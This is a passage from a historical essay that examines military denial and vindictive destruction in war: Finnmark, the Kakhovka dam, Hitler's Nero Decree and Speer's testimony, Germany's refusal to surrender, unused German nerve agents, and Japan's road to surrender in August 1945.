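"Soon" means before the fighting is likely to end. Destroying a fuel depot easily meets this test, but destroying a steelworks that needs a year of repairs does not. The outcome still in doubt need not be that of the whole war. An army that has lost the war may still escape encirclement, and a day's delay at a river can decide whether it does. Proportion matters because almost any destruction causes some delay, so a commander could otherwise justify levelling a city to hold up one battalion for an afternoon. The fourth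 question is whether a less destructive method would work, such as carrying off a power station's control gear instead of dynamiting its turbines.

The answers should rest on what a reasonable officer in that position could have known or found out. This standard avoids hindsight without excusing a belief that nobody had checked. It also helps to ask the questions separately about each kind of target and each stage of the destruction, because one order can cover both a railway bridge and a maternity ward.

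In Finnmark, the destruction of bridges, quays and roadside houses satisfies the first two questions for October and early November. Soviet troops were on Norwegian soil, winter was coming, and Rendulic's army was still strung out along the road. The answers changed within weeks. Rendulic's own lawyers conceded that by the second half of November it was clear the Russians would not advance along the main highway. They then cited the danger of a landing in the south of the province, which was possible, but no Soviet force attempted one. German troops went on destroying the town of Hammerfest after the army completed its withdrawal in January.

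The third question counts more against the Germans. Huts far from the road could have sheltered a few ski troops, but a large force needs the road, and burning every dwelling for 40 miles around added little to the delay. On the fourth, a house can't be disabled temporarily, and a hurried rearguard can't leave engineers in every valley to see whether the enemy comes. But the Germans had a more limited option. According to his lawyers, Rendulic had decided before Hitler's order arrived to destroy road junctions, bridges, ports and the houses left empty by moving people closer together. Hitler's order went further than the commander on the spot had thought his army needed.

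The written evidence suggests several motives. Alfred Jodl's teletype contains a coherent tactical argument, a grievance about bombed German cities and an acknowledgement that the proposal came from Terboven. The early demolitions along the route look like denial. The rest looks mainly like a political operation against the exile government, with resentment used to harden the troops. Destruction that doesn't qualify as military denial may therefore have a motive other than revenge.

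### The Kakhovka dam

The Kakhovka dam on the lower Dnipro (Dnieper) broke early on 6 June 2023. Russian troops had held it since the first days of the 2022 invasion, and the front ran along the river. Water from the reservoir, which held about 18 cubic kilometres, flooded dozens of towns and villages on both banks downstream. Official death counts were in the dozens and are probably too low. The loss of the reservoir also cut off irrigation to much of southern Ukraine and deprived the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant of its main source of cooling water.

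Ukraine accuses Russia of blowing up the dam from inside. Russia denies this and blames Ukrainian attacks. Russian forces controlled the dam, and NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, recorded signals that night consistent with an explosion. The side holding the dam could have arranged an explosion inside it far more easily. But earlier fighting had damaged the dam, and the Russians had let the water rise unusually high that spring, so some engineers think neglect contributed. Independent investigators have not had free access to the site, and no publicly known court ruling has settled who was responsible. Russia was most likely responsible, but this is still an inference.

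If Russian forces destroyed the Kakhovka dam, the act had some military purpose, because the road across it was a possible crossing and Ukraine had just begun a major counter-offensive whose outcome was open. The flood made it much harder to cross the lower river for a few weeks. But the main Ukrainian attacks were coming elsewhere, and the water also swept away Russian positions on the low eastern bank. Russian troops had already shown that they could deny the crossing with less damage. When they withdrew from Kherson in November 2022, they blew up a section of the roadway over the dam and left the reservoir in place. The destruction therefore does badly on the third and fourth questions, since it deprived a whole region of its water and gained only a few weeks' delay on a secondary front.

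There is almost no evidence on the fifth, and no order has come to light. Ukraine's security service published what it called an intercepted call, in which a Russian soldier said that a sabotage group had meant to frighten people and had done more damage than it planned. If genuine, the call would point to intimidation that went wrong, but nobody has independently verified it, and a soldier repeating rumors is an unreliable source.

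Russia could not rely on the home-territory exception in Article 54, because almost all states regard the area as Ukrainian. Ukraine could not have relied on it either, because it did not control the dam. Article 56 of the protocol, to which both states are parties, separately protects dams from attacks that would release "dangerous forces" and cause severe civilian losses. The International Committee of the Red Cross includes the same concern in its rules on the environment in war. Lawyers can still dispute whether a force "attacks" a dam that it already holds.

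### Mixed motives

An obvious objection to any such test is that leaders act from several motives at once, and nobody can measure how much each one mattered. Terboven wanted to keep his power, Hitler may have wanted that and a slower Russian advance, and some of the men who set the fires may have been thinking of their bombed homes. Hayashi, writing for the Lieber Institute, raises a related difficulty. If the Soviets had pursued, the burned houses would have slowed them, so it is unclear why it should matter that Terboven proposed the burning for another reason.

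The first four questions can be answered without knowing the motive. A bridge that enemy tanks would have crossed the next morning was a sensible target even if the officer who blew it up hated everyone on the far bank. If the enemy could not have reached a hospital for a month, it was a bad target, even if the officer sincerely thought otherwise. Motive is only evidence, and it is most useful when the other answers are close or when someone has to predict what a leader will do next. A commander who burns property to delay a pursuit, unlike one who does it to punish, has a reason to stop when the pursuit stops.

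Calling destruction vindictive requires evidence that someone wanted the harm itself. Showing that the destruction had no adequate military use is not enough, because panic, habit and political calculation can also produce useless ruin. The best evidence is a choice that gave up a military advantage, such as using scarce explosives on a waterworks while leaving a bridge open in the enemy's path.

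## Hitler's Nero Decree and Germany's fight to the end

In the Nero Decree, Hitler gave only military reasons for destroying Germany's infrastructure. Most of the direct evidence that he wanted to harm the Germans themselves comes from Albert Speer, who wrote some of it while petitioning Hitler and gave the rest while on trial for his life. The case that the decree was an act of revenge therefore depends heavily on how far historians can trust Speer.

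### What the decree ordered

The decree consists of a short argument and three numbered commands. Hitler began by claiming that Germany's struggle for existence forced it to use every means, "even within Reich territory", to weaken the enemy and stop his advance. The memorial project Mahnmal Koblenz (2020) notes that German forces had followed the same policy in eastern and south-eastern Europe since 1943. The decree extended it to Germany.

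Hitler then addressed the objection that Germans might need these installations themselves. He called it a mistake to think that plants left standing, or only temporarily paralysed, would be useful once Germany had recaptured the lost territory, because the retreating enemy would leave nothing but scorched earth. Hitler was assuming that the enemy would retreat, but the Americans had held a bridge over the Rhine since 7 March, and Germany's last offensive, in Hungary, had collapsed on 16 March, according to The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall*.

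The decree's first command covered all military, transport, communications, industrial and supply installations, and any other assets that the enemy might use to continue the fight. The English translation refers to use "either now or later", with no apparent time limit. The German wording, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Hitlers „Verbrannte Erde“ Befehl (Nero-Befehl)*, is slightly narrower and closer to "immediately or in the foreseeable future". But it also includes the word *irgendwie*, "in any way", which makes almost anything eligible. A waterworks would qualify because it could supply enemy soldiers, and Hitler made no exception for water, food or hospitals.

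In the second command, Hitler made army commanders responsible for destroying military targets, including transport and communications. He made the Gauleiters, the Nazi Party's regional leaders, responsible for destroying factories, supply installations and other assets, and told the troops to help them. In the third command, he told officers to pass the decree on quickly and cancelled all contrary instructions.

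More detailed orders followed within days. Speer summarised them for the Nuremberg judges in June 1946, in testimony printed in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT*. The Gauleiters were to destroy gasworks, waterworks, and stores of food and clothing. The army was to destroy all bridges, railway installations, ships and locomotives to create what one order called a "traffic desert". On 23 March Martin Bormann, who ran the party's central office, ordered people near both fronts to move to the middle of the country, along with foreign workers and prisoners of war. Millions would have had to walk, and Speer said nobody had arranged to feed them. He said these orders alone would have caused a catastrophic famine.

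### Speer as a witness

Speer's letter of 29 March, written eleven days after the conversation, is the source for Hitler's remark that a defeated nation did not need even the means of a primitive existence. At Nuremberg, Speer offered the letter as proof that Hitler had said this. It is weaker evidence than he claimed, because he also testified that Hitler refused to accept the letter and so never had occasion to confirm or correct Speer's account.

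Speer's letter also contains at least one claim that he later contradicted. He told Hitler that until that conversation he had believed with all his heart in a successful end to the war. Yet that same day he had submitted a memorandum predicting Germany's collapse within weeks, and he later told the judges that he had been planning since mid-February to kill Hitler by putting poison gas into the air intake of his bunker. The claim was probably flattery, understandable in a letter to a man who could have had him shot, but that does not make the reported remark false. Speer would have gained little by inventing an outrageous statement and attributing it to Hitler in a letter meant to persuade him.

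As a defendant, Speer had different reasons to shape the story. He risked the death penalty and wanted the judges to see him as the man who had protected the Germans from Hitler. Some of his testimony was careless. He said that Hitler had eight officers shot on 18 March for failing to destroy a bridge. He presumably meant the Remagen bridge, where a special court condemned five officers and firing squads shot four. He also told the judges that German discipline made officials likely to carry out the destruction orders, which made his resistance look essential. But shortly before, he had said that after January 1945 anyone could put through a reasonable measure against official policy, which made it look easy.

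His account of Hitler's motive shifted as well. In 1946 he said that Hitler had confused his own fate with that of the German people. In a 1977 affidavit, printed in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nuremberg Trials*, he said that the German people had ultimately meant nothing to Hitler, whose driving force was hatred of the Jews. These are different motives, although either could have led Hitler to give the same order.

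Better evidence for the remark comes from before the war turned against Germany. In November 1941, according to the German minutes, Hitler told the Danish foreign minister, Erik Scavenius, that if the German people were no longer strong enough to fight for their existence, they should perish, and he would shed no tears for them. Speer also recalled Hitler telling the Gauleiters in the summer of 1944 that a defeated German people would have proved too weak and failed the test of history, and he named a fellow defendant, Baldur von Schirach, as a witness. Speer's report of March 1945 fits both statements, so he probably gave the gist of the conversation correctly, even if the wording is his own.

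### What the Germans destroyed and what they spared

In his memorandum of 18 March, Speer predicted Germany's final collapse in four to eight weeks. Germany surrendered just over seven weeks later. Speer wrote that nobody had the right to destroy factories, mines, power stations or railways as the fighting moved into Germany. He warned that the planned demolition of bridges would damage transport more thoroughly than the air raids of recent weeks. He argued that if the enemy wanted to destroy the nation, the enemy should do it and bear the historical shame.

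Speer left a second memorandum of the same date out of this story. Schwendemann (2003), in *Drastic Measures to Defend the Reich at the Oder and the Rhine*, drew attention to this forgotten text, in which Speer called for "drastic measures" to hold the two rivers. Speer thought that a few more weeks of stubborn defence might still win the enemy's respect and bring a better end to the war. He was therefore advising Hitler on how to prolong the fighting on the same day that, by his later account, he was trying to save the nation from a pointless struggle.

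Hitler summoned Speer on 29 March, having heard that he was telling Gauleiters the war was lost. He demanded that Speer retract this and gave him 24 hours to think, during which Speer wrote his letter. When Hitler refused to accept it, Speer promised that Hitler could still rely on him, and Hitler gave him back control of industrial demolitions.

The resulting order of 30 March was much milder than the decree. Officials were to destroy industrial plants only to keep the enemy from using them, and they could cripple most plants instead of demolishing them. Hitler had dismissed crippling plants as a mistake eleven days earlier. Speer at once reissued his old instructions for protecting industry. He did not show them to Hitler, although the order required him to.

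Bridges were harder to save. In early April, Speer had orders sent out in the name of General August Winter, of the armed forces high command, to preserve important railway lines. He admitted that he had no power to do so, but thought the orders would at least add to the confusion. On 7 April, Hitler still ordered officials to destroy militarily important bridges, under threat of severe punishment, but told them only to disable much of the rest of the transport network. Handwritten corrections by both men in the archive file on the amending orders show that Hitler bargained over the wording with Speer, even though he knew Speer opposed the whole policy.

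German troops blew up bridges almost everywhere they retreated. This was normal practice for a retreating army, and the decree mostly confirmed it. German engineers had blown up the Rhine bridge at Bonn on 8 March, eleven days before the decree, though Deutschlandmuseum's *Hitler's "Nero Order"* illustrates the decree with a photograph of the wreckage. Industry fared far better, and economic historians estimate that western Germany still had about a fifth more industrial plant in 1945 than in 1936, despite years of bombing.

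The difference probably largely reflects who could disobey unnoticed. An officer who left a bridge standing risked a firing squad as soon as enemy tanks crossed it, and Hitler had publicised the Remagen executions as a warning. A mine manager could delay, lose the paperwork or hide the explosives, and the enemy might arrive before anyone checked. Speer said that he ordered explosives in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, to be thrown down the mines, and that he gave machine pistols to the most important plants so their staff could drive off demolition parties. American forces surrounded the Ruhr on 1 April, less than two weeks after the decree.

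The historian Ian Kershaw, quoted by The National WWII Museum, called the failure to carry out the decree "the first obvious sign that Hitler's authority was beginning to wane". Hitler's retreat on 30 March supports this view. A few months earlier, he would hardly have restored the powers of a minister who had told regional leaders that the war was lost. But most of the army went on obeying for another six weeks. Hitler's authority failed first where people could easily hide their disobedience and would need their factory or mine after the war.

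Historians disagree about how much credit Speer deserves. *German History in Documents and Images* says that he, together with the army and the administration, largely prevented the destruction. Richard J. Evans, quoted in *Nero Decree*, called Speer's recollection "pure invention". Managers, workers, mayors and local commanders had their own reasons to save what they could, and many would have done so without instructions from Berlin. Speer himself told the court that only a few dozen unreasonable people remained in a nation of eighty million. If that was even roughly true, the decree would mostly have failed without him. He did provide legal cover, because after 30 March a manager who refused to blow up his plant could point to a minister's instructions. Speer may also have been thinking of his own future, since he hoped for a part in rebuilding Germany.

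### Denial or punishment

Of the decree's targets, only bridges and railways near the front do well on the five questions for identifying military denial, because the enemy could use them at once. In the east, destroying them might also delay the enemy long enough for German soldiers and refugees to escape westwards, which was still possible although the war was lost. In the west, the delay was short and served little purpose. American engineers had floating bridges across the Rhine at Remagen within four days of capturing the existing bridge there, while German towns would have to manage without their bridges for years.

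Destroying factories, mines and waterworks fails the first two tests, which are whether the enemy needed them and whether temporary damage would have been enough. The Allies brought their own supplies and did not need German steel to finish a war that would be over in weeks. The decree is unusually clear evidence on the second test, because it shows that Hitler considered temporary damage and rejected it. His stated reason assumed that Germany would retake the lost territory, which no competent officer expected.

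Nearly all the harm would have fallen on Germans, who would have lost their water, power and transport. The Allies might have been delayed by a few days. This resembles the case in the preference model where a leader must care more than 40 times as much about hurting the enemy as about his own people to order the destruction. Hatred of the Allies is therefore a poor explanation for the decree, unless Hitler cared almost nothing for the Germans or thought they were doomed anyway.

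Speer's letter contains hints of both, and of something worse. If Hitler believed the nation was bound to perish with the war, even a trivial military gain would have justified wrecking its waterworks. But that belief gave him no reason to call destroying the means of life "better", as Speer reported he did. To prefer that destruction, he had to see the survival of defeated Germans as a bad thing.

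The order of 30 March is hard to reconcile with the view that Hitler was determined to punish his people, because it let them keep their factories in repairable condition. He may have lacked the strength to resist Speer, or his wish to see the Germans ruined may have been more a bitter mood than a fixed aim. He probably did want the harm for a time, and justified it with a military argument that his officers could accept. But he pursued it much less persistently than he continued the war.

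### Why Germany fought until May

Keeping the army in the field killed far more Germans than the Nero Decree did. The military historian Rüdiger Overmans, whose findings Weapons and Warfare summarises, estimated that about 1.23 million German military personnel died in the last four months of the war, or roughly 300,000 a month, compared with about 100,000 a month on the eastern front in 1944. January 1945 was the worst month of the war, with around 450,000 deaths. At the four-month average, about half a million would have died in the seven weeks between the decree and the surrender.

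These estimates come from a sample of personnel files and are least certain for 1945, when improvised units kept few records and the army had largely stopped registering graves. *German casualties in World War II* notes that Overmans put total German military deaths at 5.3 million, a million more than in the German government's records. By his figures, nearly a quarter of the 5.3 million died in those four months.

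Kershaw's *The End* (2011) explains Germany's fight to the end mainly by the way Hitler ruled. Hitler was head of state, head of government, party leader and commander of the army. His cabinet had not met since 1938, and Germany's other leaders had no body in which they could even discuss removing him. After the failed attempt on his life in July 1944, they watched one another more closely. In Italy, by contrast, Fascist leaders had voted against Mussolini in July 1943, after which the king dismissed him, and Japan still had a cabinet and an emperor who could agree to stop fighting.

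Speer's testimony fits this account. He said that no group of advisers ever asked Hitler to end the war, because each adviser saw himself as a subordinate or a technical expert. Meanwhile Bormann, the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels and the labour leader Robert Ley pressed for more extreme measures. On 21 April, Speer recorded a speech at the Hamburg radio station with instructions for the last phase of the war. The staff were willing to broadcast it only after Hitler's death, which would release them from their oath to him.

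The timing of the surrender is strong evidence for Kershaw's view. Within four days of Hitler's death, his successor, Admiral Karl Dönitz, arranged the surrender of a large force in the north-west to the British, and the rest of the armed forces surrendered four days later. The same generals commanded much the same troops as before Hitler's death. However, German commanders in Italy had signed a surrender on 29 April, while Hitler was still alive, so the structure of his rule made surrender difficult but not impossible.

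Terror helps explain why ordinary soldiers obeyed. The historian Ulrich Herbert, interviewed by t-online in 2020, asked what alternative they had. They were under orders, and deserting was very risky, though more of them did so in the final phase. German military courts had roughly 20,000 people executed during the war, compared with 48 German soldiers in the First World War. From February 1945, summary courts could also condemn civilians for defeatism. Even so, more than 300,000 German troops surrendered in the Ruhr in April. Terror worked best while soldiers were closer to their own officers than to the enemy. Terror also does not explain why the generals, who ran much of it, kept fighting.

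In the east, soldiers had good reason to fear defeat. Soviet troops raped and killed German civilians on a huge scale as they advanced, and many Germans knew what their own side had done in the Soviet Union. Overmans estimated that about two-thirds of the deaths in the last phase occurred on the eastern front. Some Nuremberg defendants claimed that Germany had fought on to protect refugees. Speer denied it, saying that most of the last reserves of tanks and ammunition went to the west until the middle of April. His account is doubtful, because Hitler had sent his strongest remaining armoured force to Hungary, but that force was there mainly to protect oilfields and did nothing for the refugees in Prussia and Silesia. Fear of the Red Army explains why many soldiers kept fighting and why Dönitz stalled during the first week of May so that more people could reach the west, but it doesn't explain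 Hitler's decisions.

Roosevelt and Churchill had demanded unconditional surrender since January 1943. Critics argue that this demand gave German generals nothing to gain by overthrowing Hitler, and Goebbels used it to persuade Germans that the Allies meant to destroy them. It may have kept some people from joining the plot against Hitler, but the officers who tried to kill him in 1944 acted in spite of it, and Dönitz accepted unconditional surrender within days of taking over. Hitler showed little interest in terms of any kind. Speer recalled him saying on 23 April 1945 that Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, could negotiate the surrender, since it didn't matter who did it.

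Hitler's refusal to surrender went back to 1918. He had been a soldier in the First World War and believed it ended because traitors at home gave up while the army could still fight. On 1 September 1939, announcing the attack on Poland, he told the German parliament that November 1918 would never be repeated. He expected to win at the time, so this cannot have been an excuse for a lost war. His view of 1918 also accounts for his ferocity towards defeatists. It explains only what Hitler wanted, however, and the war went on because nobody removed him and because most Germans in uniform had some reason of their own to keep obeying.

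### How far Hitler wanted a Götterdämmerung

Writers often call the end of Nazi Germany a *Götterdämmerung*, after the Wagner opera that closes with the hall of the gods in flames. The word suggests that Hitler wanted and arranged a spectacular downfall. The German historian Bernd Wegner argued for a serious version of this idea in a 2000 essay on the "choreography" of the downfall. He thought that Hitler, once he saw he could not win, tried to shape a heroic defeat that would inspire later generations.

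Some of the evidence is early and reliable, such as Hitler's statement in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s that Germany would either be a world power or not exist at all. Nicolaus von Below, his air force adjutant, remembered him saying around the new year of 1945 that they might go under but would take a world with them. This recollection may be less reliable, because Below published it 35 years later, in 1980, when the image of a Wagnerian ending had become familiar.

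Hitler neither staged nor took part in the most theatrical scenes. In April 1945, Goebbels told his staff that in a hundred years audiences would watch a colour film about those days, and urged them to behave so that nobody would boo when they came on screen. Speer arranged a Berlin Philharmonic concert that included the finale of *Götterdämmerung* and described it in his memoirs.

Hitler made little spectacle of his own death. He shot himself in a closed room and had his body burned so that his enemies could not display it. In his political testament, signed early on 29 April, the day before he died, he appointed a new president and a complete cabinet, told them to continue the war, and looked forward to a rebirth of National Socialism. He may have been posing for history, but he would not have appointed ministers if he had been sure that the nation had no future. Until the middle of April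 he also hoped that the Allies would quarrel, and Roosevelt's death on the 12th briefly encouraged him. This hope fits gambling for resurrection better than staging an ending.

The documents show that Hitler refused to surrender and cared how posterity would judge the refusal, but not that he planned to destroy Germany as a final act. That idea treats the Nero Decree, Speer's report of one conversation and Hitler's suicide as parts of a single plan, and later writers have supplied much of the connection between them.

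### The nerve agents that Germany did not use

Hitler also had nerve agents that he could have used against his enemies but did not. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas But Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* recounts that the chemist Gerhard Schrader was looking for a cheaper pesticide in December 1936 when he made tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than the gases of the First World War. He made sarin two years later. By 1944, according to *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons*, Germany had produced more than 12,000 tons of tabun and a smaller amount of sarin. The Allies had no nerve agents and did not know Germany had them.

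Goebbels, Bormann and Ley wanted to use poison gas. Speer told the Nuremberg court, in testimony held by the Nuremberg Trials Project, that the military leaders thought this insane because the Allies controlled the air and could gas Germany's unprotected cities. But the Bangor Daily News article *Hitler gassed Jews during WWII but refused to use sarin against military* (2017) reports that officers pleaded with Hitler to use sarin. Both accounts could be true if individual officers pleaded for it while the high command was opposed.

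Fear of retaliation is the best-supported explanation, and The Wilson Quarterly's *Weapons of Fear*, a review of a history of chemical warfare, gives the same one. In May 1942, Churchill publicly threatened to drop gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. A year later, according to testimony in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*, Otto Ambros, a chemist and manager at the chemical company IG Farben, told Hitler that stocks of most gases were less than half of what the general staff wanted. When Hitler asked what the other side had, Ambros replied that the Allies could probably make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler said that Germany at least had a monopoly on tabun, but Ambros told him that it was probably known abroad. He added, according to the next page of the record at PHDN, that other countries could soon produce it in much larger quantities.

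Ambros was wrong about what the Allies knew, and his mistake helped to deter Hitler. But he gave this testimony as a defendant, and it made him look like the man who had talked Hitler out of using nerve gas. Speer made a similar claim, saying that he cut off the supply of ingredients in November 1944, although Hitler had insisted that production continue, and that production ended by January 1945. The Red Army reached the area of the main tabun factory, in Silesia, that month, so production there would have stopped soon anyway.

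A more personal explanation is that Hitler himself was gassed in 1918 and knew what it was like. Bangor Daily News presents this as speculation, and he can't have objected to gas in general, since his regime used it to murder Jews in enormous numbers. According to Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn't Happen*, Göring gave the practical reason that the German army relied on horses. Gas would have killed the animals that pulled its guns and supplies. This could explain why the army did not want gas on its own front, but it hardly explains why Hitler did not use gas on London.

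Fear of retaliation convincingly explains why Hitler did not use gas in 1943, but it is a weaker explanation for March 1945. If he had stopped caring whether Germans survived, the prospect of gas attacks on their cities should no longer have restrained him. No surviving document establishes why he still held back. He may have cared more about Germans' survival than Speer's report suggests. He may also have doubted that he could deliver the gas, because his air force had little fuel and the generals had already resisted a proposal by Goebbels to renounce the Geneva Convention.

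Hitler ordered the demolition of German waterworks but never ordered the use of the nerve gas tabun against the Allies. A leader driven mainly by hatred of the victors would have been more likely to use the gas than to destroy his own country's waterworks. German crews kept firing V-2 rockets with conventional warheads at London and Antwerp until late March.

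## Japan in 1945: the call for national death and the decision to surrender

Japan's wartime leaders called on the whole nation to die, far more openly than Hitler did. They also planned a last battle on the home islands in which teenagers and men of sixty would fight beside the army. In August 1945 they surrendered instead, with millions of soldiers still under arms.

### The shattered jewel

The Japanese word for this kind of death was *gyokusai*, "shattered jewel". Hiroaki Sato (2008), in *Gyokusai or “Shattering like a Jewel”*, traces it to the *History of North Qi*, a chronicle of a short-lived sixth-century Chinese dynasty. In the passage he quotes, a great man would rather die as a jewel shatters than last like an untouched roof tile. The image describes one person choosing honour over safety, but Japan's Imperial Headquarters used it for the loss of entire garrisons.

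Headquarters first used the word gyokusai officially after the battle for Attu, an Aleutian island off Alaska. According to the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records, 15,000 American soldiers landed there on 12 May 1943 to attack about 2,500 Japanese. The Japanese high command tried to send a rescue fleet, but the ships were too far away. On 29 May Colonel Yasuyo Yamazaki, the garrison commander, reported by radio that the lightly wounded had killed themselves, that medics had killed the seriously wounded, and that he had armed the civilian employees for a final charge. Headquarters announced the gyokusai the next day. In June a government picture magazine urged its readers to press on past the bodies of these brave men.

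Eiichiro Jo, one of the emperor's aides, noted in his diary that "moving stories" from the front often seemed intended to make up for operational failures. Headquarters had left the men on Attu without reinforcements, and by calling their deaths a gyokusai it could present this failure as an example to the nation.

In February 1944 Prime Minister Hideki Tojo extended the call to die to the whole population with the slogan "hundred million gyokusai". Japan proper had only about 70 million people, so, as Hiroaki Sato points out, the figure included Japan's Korean and Taiwanese subjects. Commanders also used the slogan to press reluctant subordinates. In April 1945 Vice-Admiral Seiichi Ito hesitated to take the battleship *Yamato* and nine other ships to Okinawa without air cover. The fleet's chief of staff asked him to die gallantly ahead of the hundred million. Ito sailed, and American aircraft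 sank six of the ten ships and killed about 3,700 men.

It is harder to establish what civilians thought of the call for national death. About 5,000 people, many of them civilians, killed themselves on Saipan in 1944. On Okinawa in 1945, the fighting killed an estimated 100,000 civilians, between a quarter and a third of the population. Some Okinawans killed themselves and their families, sometimes because Japanese soldiers forced them to. The soldiers' role is still a bitter subject there, and in 2007 Okinawans held a huge rally after the education ministry removed it from school textbooks. In a 1948 book quoted by Hiroaki Sato, the American writer Helen Mears attributed many of the mass suicides to despair and fear of what the Americans would do. These people were trapped on a battlefield and had heard for years that the enemy was savage, so their deaths are poor evidence that they believed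 in the slogan.

On the main islands, the government doubted its people's loyalty. Navy Minister Mitsumasa Yonai told a confidant in August 1945 that hostility to the emperor and the government was increasing rapidly, the Taipei Times (2005) reports from records released that year. When American researchers interviewed civilians after the war, almost two-thirds said they had reached a point before the surrender where they felt unable to go on, though they had some reason to say this to an occupying power. Their behaviour is better evidence, because only several hundred people, mostly soldiers, killed themselves after the emperor told them to stop fighting. Civilians might still have fought if the Americans had landed and the emperor had kept silent.

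### Ketsu-Go

In April 1945 the high command issued Ketsu-Go (roughly "decisive operation"), its plan for defending the home islands. According to Richard Frank's *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*, Japanese leaders thought that the Americans had enormous material power but brittle morale. If Japan defeated the first landing or inflicted terrible losses on it, they expected to negotiate a peace far short of unconditional surrender.

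Japanese planners correctly predicted that the Americans would land on Kyushu. American commanders would want land-based fighters to cover the landing, and fighters from Okinawa could reach only southern Kyushu and Shikoku. Kyushu had the better airfields and harbours, and the planners could tell from a map which of its beaches an army could use. By August the Japanese had 14 divisions and 11 brigades on the island, including divisions brought back from Manchuria. The navy prepared suicide boats and submarines. Japan had also turned its flight schools into a suicide force, and had about 10,700 aircraft in all. The army's air commander later said he had meant to send all his aircraft on suicide missions eventually.

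The government expected healthy men from 15 to 60 and women from 17 to 40 to join the defence. A text published by Japan's transport and infrastructure ministry (MLIT) describes preparations around one naval air base in Kyushu, where schools stopped teaching in February. Trainees practised jumping out of camouflaged foxholes with explosives to attack tanks, and civilians drilled with sharpened bamboo spears. According to the Federation of American Scientists, civilian defence units were to wage guerrilla war inland if the army failed to hold the beaches.

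An imperial conference in June approved Ketsu-Go. Staff papers for the same meeting predicted that food supplies would collapse over the following year and that much of the population could starve. The leaders therefore knew they were risking many more lives than the battle itself would take.

Despite the slogan about dying beautifully, the planners saw these deaths as a way to increase the invaders' losses and bargain for better peace terms. Ketsu-Go was also a gamble, since Japan had to do well in a real battle before it could get those terms. Even Vice-Admiral Takijiro Onishi, who had organised the first kamikaze attacks, saw mass death as a means to victory. On 13 August he told the foreign minister and the chiefs of staff that Japan could win if it was ready to sacrifice 20 million lives.

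The plan worried the Americans. They had based their invasion of Kyushu on a superiority of three to one, but in July their codebreakers began to uncover the Japanese build-up. On 29 July General Douglas MacArthur's intelligence chief warned that the ratio might approach one to one. MacArthur dismissed the reports as greatly exaggerated, but his superiors in Washington took them seriously. The joint chiefs of staff had also noted that no Japanese unit had surrendered as a body during the war, and they feared that troops might fight on even if their government gave up.

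The prospect of heavy losses gave the Americans a reason to look for ways to avoid an invasion, but it did not make them soften their terms enough to satisfy Tokyo. The US Navy had long thought invading Japan was folly and preferred a blockade, which could have starved millions. The atomic bomb offered another alternative. Ketsu-Go, the plan to defend the home islands, could work only if the Americans landed. Without a landing, Frank observes, the military leaders had nothing to offer except national suicide.

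Japan's leaders had also never agreed on the peace terms they wanted. In June the emperor's closest adviser, Koichi Kido, proposed asking the Soviet Union, which was still neutral towards Japan, to mediate. According to the National WWII Museum's *To Bear the Unbearable*, Kido hoped for something like the Treaty of Versailles, in which Japan would give up its conquests and disarm for a period but not be occupied. Japan's ambassador in Moscow, Naotake Sato, kept asking Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo for terms and never received any. In July he cabled that it was meaningless to prove one's devotion to the emperor "by wrecking the State". Togo rejected his suggestion that Japan should surrender if it could keep the imperial house. American codebreakers read the whole exchange, so Washington had good reason to think that even a promise to preserve the throne might not end the war.

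### From Hiroshima to the broadcast

Six men sat on Japan's Supreme War Council: Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki, Togo, Yonai, Army Minister Korechika Anami, and the army and navy chiefs of staff, Yoshijiro Umezu and Soemu Toyoda. Cabinet decisions had to be unanimous, and Anami could bring the cabinet down by resigning. By custom, Emperor Hirohito did not overrule his ministers.

When the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration on 26 July, Suzuki told reporters that Japan would ignore it. Stalin had not signed it, which encouraged the Japanese to keep hoping he would mediate.

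On 6 August, an American bomber destroyed Hiroshima. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified and translated documents, puts the immediate deaths at 70,000 or more.

President Truman's announcement that the bomb dropped on Hiroshima was atomic reached Tokyo at about one in the morning on 7 August. In cabinet, the army questioned whether the announcement was true and asked to wait for investigators. That afternoon Togo cabled the ambassador to press the Soviets for a reply.

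At noon on 8 August, Togo learned that Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, would receive the Japanese ambassador that night. Later that day the emperor told Togo that the war must end as soon as possible. At 11 p.m. Japanese time, Molotov told the ambassador that the Soviet Union was declaring war.

Soviet troops invaded Manchuria early on 9 August, and the Supreme War Council met that morning. News of the second atomic bomb, on Nagasaki, arrived during the meeting but changed nobody's position. All six men were now prepared to discuss accepting the Potsdam terms but disagreed about the conditions. In the usual account, given by the Veterans Breakfast Club among others, the only condition Suzuki, Togo and Yonai wanted was that the emperor's position be preserved. Anami, Umezu and Toyoda also wanted Japan to disarm its own forces, try its own war criminals and escape occupation,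 or at least have it strictly limited. Burr's commentary suggests that the four conditions had wider support in the council at first. The cabinet could not agree either.

Shortly before midnight on 9 August, the emperor joined his advisers in the palace air-raid shelter. Anami hinted at civil war. At about two in the morning on 10 August, Hirohito sided with those who wanted a single condition and reproached the military for the gap between its plans and its performance. But Kiichiro Hiranuma, an extreme nationalist who headed the privy council, had widened that condition. Togo's version asked the Allies to leave the imperial house in place. The message Japan sent asked them to respect the emperor's "prerogatives" as a sovereign ruler, which could have left him above any constitution. Truman would not agree to this, though he ordered a halt to further atomic bombing.

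On **12 August**, the American answer, known as the Byrnes Note after the US secretary of state, reached Tokyo. The Americans neither promised to keep the emperor nor threatened to remove him. They said that he would be subject to the Allied supreme commander and that the Japanese people would eventually choose their own form of government. Umezu and Toyoda told the emperor that accepting the terms would turn Japan into something like a "slave nation", and he rebuked them for jumping to conclusions.

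The cabinet split again on 13 August. Anami argued that Japan still had some power to fight. Suzuki thought the American terms offered a "dim hope in the dark" of saving the emperor.

At 10:50 a.m. on 14 August, Hirohito met the cabinet and the council together, heard the objections and told them to accept the Allied terms. He said that continuing the war would reduce the nation to ashes. He recorded a speech for the radio that night. Junior officers then killed the commander of the Imperial Guards, issued false orders in his name, occupied the palace and searched for the recording. They failed to find it, and General Shizuichi Tanaka, who commanded the army in the Tokyo region, persuaded the guards to go back to barracks.

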